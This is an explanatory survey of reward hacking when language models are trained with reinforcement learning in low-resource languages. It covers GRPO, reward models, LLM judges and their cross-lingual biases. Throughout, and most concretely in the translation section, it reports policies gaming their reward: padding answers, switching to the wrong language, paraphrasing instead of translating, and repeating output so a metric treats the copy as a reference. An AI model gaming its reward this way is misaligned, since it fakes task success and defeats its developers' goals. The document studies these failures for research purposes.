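# Reward hacking in low-resource languages

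## What reward hacking is and what makes a language low-resource

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a system raises its training score without doing what the designers of the score wanted. Large language models are open to it because developers usually do more than teach them to predict text. They also train a model by scoring answers it writes and adjusting it towards whatever scored well. The score is usually called the proxy reward because it stands in for a judgement of quality that nobody can write down in full. Most work on this kind of training concerns English and Chinese, as Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) note in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. It is therefore unclear whether reward hacking looks different in a language that made up very little of the training data for either the model that writes the answers or the model that scores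 them.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking formally. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, let $r^*(x,y)$ be the quality people want and $\tilde r(x,y)$ the proxy reward. The difference, $\Delta = r^* - \tilde r$, is the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that have a high $\tilde r$ and a worse $r^*$. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses much the same definition, and both take it from Skalse and colleagues (2022), who require that the true objective get worse as the proxy rises. Everyday usage is looser and also covers behaviour that earns reward but does nothing for the goal.

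### Training a policy against a score

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In each round, or step, the developer draws a batch of prompts and the policy writes several outputs for each one. A scorer gives every output a number, the reward. An update then changes the policy's weights so that better-scoring outputs become more probable and worse ones less so, and the next round starts from the changed policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives typical figures of 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, or 512 scored outputs per step, over 10,400 steps for the first version of the model.

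"Better-scoring" needs a standard of comparison. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes it from the other outputs to the same prompt. If the $G$ outputs in a group have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

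Suppose four outputs earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the first output has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. The update pushes the policy towards the first output and away from the rest.

Under this formula, a fault that every output in the group shares to the same degree cancels out. If a policy that should answer in Yoruba uses about the same amount of English in all sixteen attempts, the comparison does not penalize the English, however low the scorer marks it. Any trait that correlates with higher scores becomes more probable, whether or not anyone intended it.

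The last ingredient is a brake. Most developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model (usually the policy as it was before this stage), and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities have come apart, and is zero when they are identical. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that in this form the penalty is large where the policy gives substantial probability to text that the reference model found improbable. It should therefore do little against a habit that the starting model already had, and a model with little training in a language may well start out with a habit of slipping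 into English.

The penalty is optional and often weak. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the policy could drift further from the original model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training runs, recommends a $\beta$ of at least 0.005 to counter one common kind of hacking. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty.

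### Where the reward comes from

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training data are pairs of outputs to the same prompt, each pair with a label for the preferred one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of describing paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the chosen output $y_c$ beats the rejected output $y_r$, and training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

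$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred output has a clearly higher score. As Lambert points out, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the model learns to rank outputs, and it can learn to rank them only on features that differ within the pairs. If no pair compares a clean Swahili answer with one mixed with English, the loss provides no direct information about that difference, and any score the model later gives a mixed answer is extrapolated.

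An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. It requires no preference data, which makes it attractive for languages that have none. What it scores depends on the prompt's wording and on how much of the output it receives. Samuel and colleagues had a judge grade Norwegian answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and conciseness, without explicitly asking about fluency. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, hid the policy's reasoning from the judge and added separate reward terms for keeping to one script and avoiding repetition. The judge's biases, which Wang and colleagues say include linguistic ones, also pass into the reward.

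A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the policy's code against tests, with no learned judge involved. DeepSeek trained the first version of its model on correctness plus a format check, and avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to hacking at scale. However, a verifiable reward does not score anything between the question and the answer, including the language of the reasoning. A checker of numerical answers is as accurate for a problem in Amharic as for one in English, but it does not assess the language used in either case.

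### Too much of a good score

Early in training, quality usually rises with the reward. Overoptimization occurs when training continues past this stage and the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stops improving and then falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the reward even on new prompts, but the reward is the wrong measure of quality.

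Padding is a common example of reward hacking in English. Human raters tend to favour longer answers, reward models learn this correlation, and a policy can then increase its reward by writing more. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a policy on human preferences between answers to open-ended questions, and average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write). To see how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, they sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared them only within each bucket, where just 2% of the gain remained. On a set of technical questions, 53% remained, so length explained less of the gain there.

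Outputs still tend to grow longer under stronger judges. When Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, used GPT-5 as the judge, average output length grew by about a third with one policy and by 37% with another. Accuracy on school mathematics also rose, so some of the extra text may have been useful. Whether it improved general conversation is harder to tell, because GPT-5 also did the final grading. Rewarding brevity instead does not solve the problem either, since the policy stopped reasoning altogether when the Indic model's developers rewarded the shortest reasoning.

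When DeepSeek trained a policy with its learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. *What Broke & Why* describes a cruder version, in which the text decays into loops. The reward holds steady or climbs, KL divergence rises, and the score from an independent judge falls, usually between steps 50 and 150. The paper recommends keeping a separate judge out of training, since errors in the reward model don't show up in the reward. Such a judge is easy to find for English, but in a language that reward models and judges handle poorly, the separate judge may have the same gaps as the reward model.

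### Scarce for which model?

Researchers have no agreed definition of a low-resource language. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found criteria ranging from the number of native speakers to the lack of basic software. The most common criterion was scarce data, though papers differed on whether that meant labelled examples, raw text or benchmarks. The number of speakers is a poor guide, since Quechua has millions and still counts as low-resource. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues for the term "low-resourced" because it describes a state, and states can change.

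The scarcity that matters for reward hacking is in the training of particular models, and there are at least three kinds. One is a shortage of pretraining text, from which a model learns to write a language at all. Another is a shortage of instruction data. Norwegian has only about 5 million speakers, yet researchers have pretrained several Norwegian models. Samuel and colleagues found that the language lacked instruction data written by people.

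Preference data is far more lopsided. Most of the open preference datasets examined in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) were 96–99% English. The exception had about 12% in other languages, mainly French and German. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, are more varied. According to *mR3* (2025), one release covers 126 languages, but English, Polish, Russian and Chinese make up about 74% of it.

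The third resource is coverage by the tokenizer, which keeps frequent strings whole as single tokens and breaks rare ones into fragments. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counted tokens for the same sentences in English and in African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median African language needed 1.88 times as many tokens as English, Amharic 7.4 times, and Bambara in the N'Ko script 8.9 times. Most training runs limit output length, and the same limit fits less than a seventh as much content in Amharic as in English. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 of its regressions, though only 24 were statistically significant. Languages with fragmented text also tend to have less training data, so the tokenizer may not be the main cause.

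How well a language is covered varies from model to model. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) ran seven tokenizers over equal samples of text. On Chinese, the tokenizer of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used 42,000 distinct tokens, while that of the older GPT-2 used 6,500. Hindi was well covered by Google's Gemma 3, whose tokens averaged 9.3 bytes of Hindi text, but poorly covered by GPT-2, whose tokens averaged 1.7.

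The policy and the scorer are often different models, so a language can be low-resource for one, both or neither. The expectations in the table are based on how training works and need to be tested experimentally.

| | Scorer strong in the language | Scorer weak in the language |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy strong** | The usual situation in English, with familiar hacks such as padding | Training may pull a fluent writer towards the scorer's mistakes |
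| **Policy weak** | The policy makes many errors, but the score can count against them | Errors are frequent and the score may miss or even favour them |

In the experiment by Samuel and colleagues, Norwegian belongs at the top right, although their judge wrote poor Norwegian. They argue that a judge only needs to understand a language, which is less demanding than writing it. A scorer can also be strong by one measure and weak by another. *Mending the Holes* (2026), a paper on translation, calls its scoring model reliable for low-resource languages because the underlying model was pretrained on 101 languages. Pretraining on a language does not by itself show how well a model ranks translations into it.

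### Telling a hack from a weakness

Behaviour counts as reward hacking only if it increases under optimization, raises the proxy reward and fails the intended goal. A bad answer in a low-resource language is little evidence of reward hacking on its own, because a weak model writes bad answers even when they aren't rewarded.

Checking whether a behavior has grown requires measuring it on the same prompts before and during training. DeepSeek did this in two training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, one of which included a language-consistency reward, an extra reward for the share of words in the target language. Consistency declined steadily in the run without this reward and held in the other. If a policy mixes languages in 10% of its outputs both before and after training, the mixing is a weakness. If the share rises from 10% to 40%, the original 10% is still a weakness, but the increase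 needs explaining.

The condition about reward rules out side effects of training. A policy trained only on English prompts may lose some of its Norwegian through forgetting, even though the loss did not raise its score. To show reward hacking, an experimenter has to find that outputs with the behaviour score higher than comparable outputs without it, or that the behaviour decreases when the reward changes.

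Showing that a model has failed the goal requires evidence from outside the reward and a clear statement of the goal. A correct answer with English reasoning serves a user who wants only the number, but not a pupil who wants to follow the steps in Bengali. Even padding does not clearly defeat the goal. In the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, the longer answers still won 58% of comparisons against the starting model's, though the simulated raters may themselves have favoured length.

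Signs that have raised suspicion of reward hacking in languages other than English include English leakage and code-switching. English leakage is English text in an output that should be in another language. Code-switching is the mixing of two or more languages within one output. Bilingual people do this every day, and it is a fault only where the task called for one language. Lambert lists switching languages and repeating text among the signs that optimization has gone wrong. Several kinds of reward might encourage code-switching. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) warns that a reward for similarity of meaning may give mixed text a high score, because the model that computes it is multilingual. *Mending the Holes* raises the same concern about a score that matches words between source and translation, since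 a copied word matches perfectly. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) suggests that policies may add just enough of the target language to pass an automatic language check.

Damaged fluency is the hardest of the three to detect. Fluency is how natural and grammatical a text reads to a native speaker, whatever its content, and a text can lack it without containing any foreign words. Software can count the English words in a Norwegian answer, but Samuel and colleagues employed five native speakers to judge whether the Norwegian sounded right.

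## What reward models can judge in languages they barely saw

A reward model trained on English preferences can score an answer in Korean because it began as a multilingual language model. Such a model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Pretraining on many languages tends to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, and preference training then fits the scoring layer to these vectors. If English pairs have trained the layer to score correct answers above evasive ones, it will do the same in Korean when the Korean answers produce roughly the same vectors as their English equivalents.

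A reward model trained on English preference pairs is less likely to learn to penalize broken grammar or answers in the wrong language, because both answers in a pair are usually in fluent English. Its internal vectors may well contain information about these faults, but its score need not depend on that information.

### Accuracy on translated preferences

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested reward models and LLM judges in 23 languages other than English in *M-REWARDBENCH*. They ran RewardBench, an English set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer, through Google Translate and removed items that make sense only in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". This left about 2,870 pairs per language. A model gets a pair right if it scores the preferred answer higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian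 and Spanish also judged a sample. After a round of corrections, they agreed with the original preference in 94–98% of cases, so translation seems to have rarely changed which answer was better, at least in those three languages.

Every model was less accurate on the translated pairs than on the English ones. LLM judges lost about 3 percentage points on average, and reward models with a scoring layer lost more than 8. The table gives the change from English accuracy, in points, for the ten best models as a group and for two of them individually.

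| | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of the top ten** | −6.2 | −5.6 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| **GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge)** | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| **URM Llama 3.1 8B (reward model)** | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |

Reasoning suffered least on average, presumably because code and equations look much the same after translation.

Accuracy was higher on average in languages with more data, but the pattern depended heavily on the model. The Tülu 2.5 reward model was right on 75.2% of pairs in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi, even though both languages are in the same class on the resource scale that Gureja and colleagues used. GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

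Reward models were 1–3 points less accurate when Gureja and colleagues translated the benchmark with a weaker system than Google Translate. Machine translation tends to be worst in low-resource languages, so a machine-translated benchmark probably exaggerates how weak reward models are in them.

A drop in accuracy can understate how often verdicts change with the language. A ten-point drop on the same pairs means that at least 10% of the verdicts changed, and more if some wrong verdicts became right. Gureja and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with its own English ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. No model reached 1, and most of the reversals they examined were in open-ended chat. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B but less consistent. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for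 LLM Alignment* (2025) found similar inconsistency and suggests that it reflects the pretraining data. A reward model built on the Chinese model Qwen was most consistent in Chinese, while models built on Llama and Gemma tended to be more consistent in English.

The benchmark also includes human-scored translations between English and German or Chinese. GPT-4o picked the better German translation 95% of the time when choosing between the best and worst of five, but only 61% when the two had similar scores. The second case is probably closer to what a scorer faces in reinforcement learning, where outputs from the same policy often resemble each other.

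The main part of M-RewardBench uses the same system to translate both answers in a pair into the same language. Its results therefore give almost no information on whether a reward model would score clumsy Hindi, or Hindi mixed with English, below good Hindi.

### English preferences against translated ones

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found that training reward models on English preferences worked better than training them on preferences translated into the target language. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese and trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. On translated RewardBench pairs, the English-trained models beat those trained in the target language by 3 to 4 points on average.

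Much of that advantage came from reasoning. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model scored 26.7 points higher than the Chinese-trained version on reasoning but 14 points lower on chat. Without the reasoning category, the Chinese-trained version would have had the higher average with either base model.

To explain the advantage, Hong and colleagues gave the models the same passages in five languages and stacked the resulting vectors into a matrix. They then calculated

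$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_5}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_5$ measure how far the vectors extend in each of five independent directions. A value of $f$ near 1 means that the vectors for the five languages have almost merged. English training kept $f$ closest to that of the original model, and Korean training raised it most. Hong and colleagues conclude that training in other languages damages multilingual knowledge the model already had. However, the target-language models also learned from machine-translated text, with whatever errors it contained. Preferences written by Korean speakers might have given a different result.

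None of the four languages is low-resource, and transfer was far from complete even among them. ArmoRM, an existing reward model that Hong and colleagues also tested, was right on 90.4% of pairs in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese.

In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested reward models in languages with much less data, including Bodo and Santali, both spoken in India. In one example, they paired a request for help with hot-wiring a car with a safe and an unsafe answer, then translated everything into Hindi and Bodo. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe one higher (−2.45 versus −3.64). Across a larger set of answers, the scores for safe and unsafe answers were clearly separated in English and Hindi but overlapped heavily in Bodo. Poor translation into Bodo could account for some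 of the overlap.

Ghosal and colleagues partly reversed this failure without changing the reward model's weights. They trained a retriever, a model that searches a collection for useful examples, to pick good and bad answers in related languages with more data, such as Hindi, and added these to the reward model's input. Accuracy rose by 12.8% in Bodo with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and by 24.2% in Santali with an 8-billion-parameter one. Gains this large without retraining suggest that the reward models had learned more about these languages than their ordinary scores reflected.

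### Newer judges and more languages

Scores on M-RewardBench have risen considerably since 2024. The *mR3* project used 100,000 examples in 72 languages to train judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Its largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached 89.2% on M-RewardBench and 90.8% on the English original. The underlying model, Qwen3 14B, scored 88.5% and 89.7% without this training, so most of the gap with English had already closed. *CroCo* (2026) also reports that a newer reward model and a newer judge beat the benchmark's original baselines. On IndoPref, a benchmark of preferences in Indonesian, the same mR3 model reached only 74.1%. The tasks differ, so language may not be the reason, but a high score on translated English pairs does not guarantee a high score on other benchmarks.

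English was still the best language for the judge's instructions and reasoning, although reasoning in the target language gained most from the training. mR3's data selection may have limited progress in the weakest languages. mR3 kept an example only if a larger model judged it correctly in all three set-ups, one with everything in English, one with translated instructions, and one with reasoning in the target language. This allowed a clean comparison of the set-ups, but it probably removed many examples in languages the larger model handled badly.

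Twenty native speakers rated the models' written reasoning from 1 to 3 in 12 languages, some of which were absent from the training data. The mR3 model averaged 2.78 for factual quality and 2.67 for logic when it reasoned in the target language, while Qwen3 14B averaged about 2.1 on both. These ratings cover only the explanations, which are weaker evidence that a model can judge answers in a language than correct rankings of those answers.

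The evidence on African languages is less encouraging. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested four open judges in 27 languages, 20 of them African. On 12,565 machine translations that people had also scored, the rank correlation between judge and human scores was between 0.22 and 0.46, depending on the judge and the prompt, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Correlations this low give some reason to doubt that these judges understood the languages well enough to grade them, even if understanding is all a judge needs, as Samuel and colleagues argued.

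Small changes to the set-up also had large effects on scores. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the judge's instructions into the language of the text, Aya Expanse's average score for the same Yoruba texts fell by 2.16 points on a five-point scale, while Gemma 3's rose by 0.76. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so poor translations may explain part of these changes. Fluency scores fell the most among the separate criteria for judging translations.

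Evidence is mixed on whether the ability to judge fluency transfers badly between languages. Mehrabi and colleagues cite Chung and Freienthal (2026), who studied artificial dialogues in three Finno-Ugric languages and found that judges' scores were stable across languages for grammar and fluency but not for coherence. Stable scores can still be wrong, but the result is evidence against a simple rule that judges transfer their ability to assess meaning and lose their ability to assess grammar.

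Simple labels seem easier for models to get right than graded scores. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to decide whether a response was a refusal, and native speakers marked 320 of its labels in each of five Indian languages as right or wrong. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.91 in Hindi and 0.85 in Tamil but only 0.56 in Telugu, though four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements. The speakers saw the model's label before they marked it, which may have raised agreement. *IndicSafe* (2026) had people label responses in South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal, and found an average kappa of 0.63 between their labels and GPT-4o's.

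*TukaBench* (2026), a study of harmful requests in African languages, found that judges agreed with people in 80% of cases in Swahili but in fewer than 60% in Yoruba and Igbo, even with labels. The studies used different judges and measures, so their figures can't be used to rank languages.

Many researchers use LLM judges in these languages without such checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used LLM judges across languages or in low-resource ones. In 23 of them, the researchers checked the judge against human judgments or known answers in at least one language, sometimes only in English. No paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

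Comparing judges with each other is a poor substitute for checking them against people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that consensus among language models is not the same as agreement with people, based on 42 judges, eight Indian languages and about 87,600 human labels. If so, keeping a second judge out of training offers limited protection against reward hacking in a low-resource language.

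The survey cites Fu and Liu (2025), who had judges score parallel texts in 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3, with less consistency in low-resource languages. Mehrabi and colleagues found on similar data that this type of statistic falls towards zero when nearly all scores are high, even if the raw scores mostly match. The figure of 0.3 may therefore understate how consistent the judges are.

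### The same answer at a different score

A scorer can rank answers well within each language and still score one language higher than another. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for the same content, using the RewardBench pairs in English and 22 other languages. Four LLM judges gave average scores that differed by 0.4–0.5 points between languages on a scale from 1 to 5. Four reward models showed a similar bias, and languages with a smaller share of the web tended to get higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top, and English was at the bottom for reward models.

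Pairwise accuracy does not measure this bias. One reward model correctly ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. But when Zhou and colleagues applied a single cut-off score to all languages, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one pair, the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that models give higher scores when they are less certain. Scores tended to be higher for text that the underlying model predicted less well, but they still differed by language after the researchers allowed for this. Zhou and colleagues say the translations were done by professional human translators, whereas Gureja and colleagues describe Google Translate followed by filtering. Some differences in score may therefore reflect changes in the content, though translation errors would more likely lower scores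 than raise them.

In GRPO, a bonus for a language cancels out when every output in the group is in that language, but it changes the advantages when the languages differ. Suppose four outputs are equally good, but the three in English score 3.0 and the one in Hindi scores 3.5. The Hindi output gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58, the same as if only the Hindi output were correct. Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to raise its reward by changing language, although they did not train a policy. The bias they measured would push a policy away from English, so it would not explain a drift towards English.

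Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, ran into the same problem in actual training. Their method has the policy answer one question in several languages, because it may answer correctly in French but wrongly in Japanese. The reward is how close the answer is in meaning to a reference answer, as measured by a multilingual model. Even exact translations of the reference received systematically different scores, and an answer in the reference's own language could score higher than a more informative one in another language.

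To correct for this, Guo and colleagues estimated the typical score of a faithful translation for each pair of languages before training. In the simpler of their two corrections, an answer $y$ in language $j$, compared with a reference $z$ in language $i$, earns

$$r(y) = s(y,z) - \lambda\,(\mu_{ij} - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $s$ is the raw similarity, $\mu_{ij}$ the average similarity of equivalent texts in the two languages, $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the average over all language pairs, and $\lambda$ the strength of the correction. The other version replaces the raw score with its rank among earlier scores for the same two languages.

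In one of their examples, the question is about a self-help book and the reference is in Korean. The correction reversed the order of two answers, lowering a Korean one from 0.937 to 0.905 and a Chinese one from 0.934 to 0.926. Even a raw difference this small can matter, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of only these two answers, the Korean one would have had an advantage of 1 and the Chinese one −1 before the correction, and the reverse after it.

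With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the full method raised the average over five benchmarks from 28.6 to 32.2, compared with 30.4 for ordinary GRPO. Guo and colleagues compared their two corrections with each other but did not report a run without either, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from calibration. They also gave no reward to answers outside the assigned language, which blocked the most direct way to exploit a difference between languages.

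The reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested favoured languages with less data, while the similarity score tended to favour the language of the reference, which in many datasets would be English. A developer would therefore have to measure each scorer's bias separately. This is harder in a low-resource language, because Guo and colleagues used a translation model to produce their equivalent texts, and where that model translates badly, the estimated correction will include its errors. Subtracting an average also cannot fix a scorer that ranks answers wrongly within a language, as the reward model did in the Bodo example.

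### Fixed pairs and a policy that searches

A judge that does well on a benchmark can still reward bad answers in training, because the benchmark's answers are fixed, while the policy keeps writing new ones and moves towards those that score well. Suppose a judge ranks 95% of benchmark pairs correctly but scores answers that mix Yoruba with English too highly. If the benchmark has few mixed answers, this fault hardly affects the judge's accuracy. But if the policy produces a few mixed answers by chance, the updates make them more common, and eventually the judge may be scoring mainly the kind of text it gets wrong.

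Gureja and colleagues say they do not know whether a high score on M-RewardBench leads to a better policy, and they cite work on English in which better reward models did not always produce better policies. Two training experiments are somewhat reassuring. Hong and colleagues used their English-trained reward models to rank a policy's answers in the four other languages, then trained the policy on the rankings. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers rose by 9.5 points on average. A similar experiment with mR3 raised a policy's win rate across 23 languages from 39.1% to 45.2%. In both cases, though, LLM judges decided the wins, and the policy learned from a fixed set of ranked answers, so it could not keep adapting to the reward model's errors. Guo and colleagues let the policy write new answers throughout training, but they rewarded similarity to a reference, and their 14 training languages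 were mostly major ones such as Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. None of these experiments trained a policy against a learned reward model in a language as low-resource as Bodo while native speakers checked whether quality rose with the reward.

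## Translation training that rewards the wrong language

Machine translation research comes closest to such an experiment, because learned scorers have existed for years and software can detect the most basic failures without a native speaker. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to translate between about a hundred languages with a learned quality score as its only reward. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%.

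### Training on a quality score alone

A quality estimation model produced the score by comparing each translation with its source sentence, without a human reference translation. This suits low-resource languages because training needs only ordinary text in one language. Liu and colleagues used a Google model that Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues describe in *MetricX-24* (2024). As a reward, its score runs from −25 to 0, where 0 means a perfect translation.

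The main policy was LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. Training used GRPO with eight outputs per sentence, on 254,000 news sentences in 1,016 translation directions (pairings of a source language with a target language). The KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, even though its $\beta$ of 0.01 was ten times DeepSeek's value.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on FLORES-101, which contains the same sentences in 101 languages. They translated from seven languages (English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili) into the others and back, 1,414 directions in total. One of their measures, spBLEU, counts the word fragments and short runs of fragments that an output shares with a human reference. The references averaged 62 tokens. The table compares three versions of the reward.

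| | Before training | Quality score only | Plus language check | Plus language check and word alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output in the wrong language** | 7.67% | 92.43% | 3.96% | 4.44% |
| **Mean output length (tokens)** | 83 | 40 | 79 | 65 |
| **Average spBLEU** | 17.3 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 19.5 |

This is reward hacking in the strict sense because the behaviour grew during training, defeated the purpose of the task, and disappeared when the researchers changed only the reward.

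### How bad translations earn good scores

Without a reference, MetricX receives only the source text and the translation. Its input doesn't include the language the user wanted, so a good Korean translation counts as a good translation even if the user asked for Chinese. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the policy should have translated an English sentence about USA Gymnastics into Chinese, but a fluent Korean version scored −2.36. In other examples, Portuguese in place of Spanish scored −1.85, and Italian in place of German scored −0.35.

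Adding a reference only partly solves the problem, as Zouhar, Chen and colleagues found in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024). They scored one system's Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese translations of the same English text against a Russian reference. On COMET, a widely used neural metric that runs from 0 to 1, the Russian translation scored 0.853, the Ukrainian 0.797 and the Chinese 0.536, compared with 0.463 for random fluent Russian sentences.

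These scorers may reward the wrong language because of the multilingual vectors they use. *ACES* (2023), a set of tests for translation metrics, suggests that these vectors may make metrics less reliable because they represent meaning in much the same way across languages.

MetricX's training data did little to correct this. Juraska and colleagues added artificial bad translations, such as gibberish, unrelated sentences and translations with words missing, but none that were in the wrong language or copied the source. The human ratings covered about 50 language pairs. The most careful ratings, by professional raters, covered only translation from English into German, Russian and Chinese, and from Chinese into English.

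A policy can also earn a good score by paraphrasing the source sentence in its original language instead of translating it. For another English sentence that should have been translated into Chinese, an English paraphrase scored −0.66, far better than a Japanese translation (−3.59) or a Chinese translation with invented details (−3.70). A paraphrase keeps the meaning almost intact, and the score has no penalty for using the wrong language.

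*Mending the Holes* reports a score of −99.19 from xCOMET, another neural metric, for an English paraphrase of the gymnastics sentence. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint. During testing, the researchers gave every output in the wrong language xCOMET's minimum score, yet a policy with 92% of its outputs in the wrong language had averages slightly above zero. Those averages would have been strongly negative if the minimum were far below zero. The intended score is probably 99.19, which is near-perfect for an untranslated sentence and higher than the Korean version's 97.90.

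Translations with extra content can score well too. One source sentence reports that a doctor discovered a drug-resistant form of tuberculosis in South Africa. A Spanish version scored −3.11 even though it added that the bacterium resists most antibiotics and requires special drugs. Liu and colleagues do not give scores for correct translations of these sentences, so their examples show that bad translations can score well, but not that they score higher than correct ones.

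In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored translations with an older quality estimation model. A correct English translation of a Chinese line about drinking Red Label whisky scored 2.84. A version that added five invented rules for drinking scored 5.60, and a German translation scored 4.58.

Omissions may be harder to exploit. Juraska and colleagues found that the previous version of MetricX ranked a shortened translation below the full one in only 58% of test pairs. Training on artificially shortened translations helped raise this to 96%. However, the scorer had reference translations in these tests, which it did not have during the policy's training.

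Liu and colleagues found another exploit in a preliminary experiment with a much smaller policy, Qwen2.5 0.5B. In the example they print, the output contains a Chinese translation, a label meaning "Chinese translation", and then the same translation again. The policy repeated itself this way in every case. They attribute this to MetricX treating the second copy as a reference. MetricX can score with or without a reference, and its training data included examples in which the translation and the reference were identical and the score was perfect.

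This explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not report testing it directly, for example by replacing the second copy with a different sentence. Juraska and colleagues had already tested plain duplication and found that MetricX-24, when given a reference translation, ranked doubled translations below single ones in more than 99% of cases. The policy also put line breaks and a label between the copies. The exploit did not appear in the two 8-billion-parameter policies, LLaMAX3 and Qwen3. Size may be the reason, though the models also differ in their earlier training.

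### A likely drift into English

When a scorer ignores the output language, a policy learns to switch languages only if switching raises its score. This is likely if the policy translates better into some languages than into others. Before training, LLaMAX3 averaged 88.7 out of 100 on xCOMET when translating into English and 53.7 when translating into Swahili. If one of eight outputs that should be in Swahili is in English, it may well get the highest score in the group, and the update then makes English more probable.

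The scorer's training data could strengthen this effect. In the human ratings that Zouhar and colleagues examined, translations from English averaged 0.84 into German and 0.51 into Gujarati, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the lowest quarter of the English–German ratings and retrained COMET, its average score for the same German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A scorer can therefore learn a typical score for each language pair, and may favour languages with good translation systems. This would be the opposite of the bias Zhou and colleagues measured in general reward models, which favoured languages with less data.

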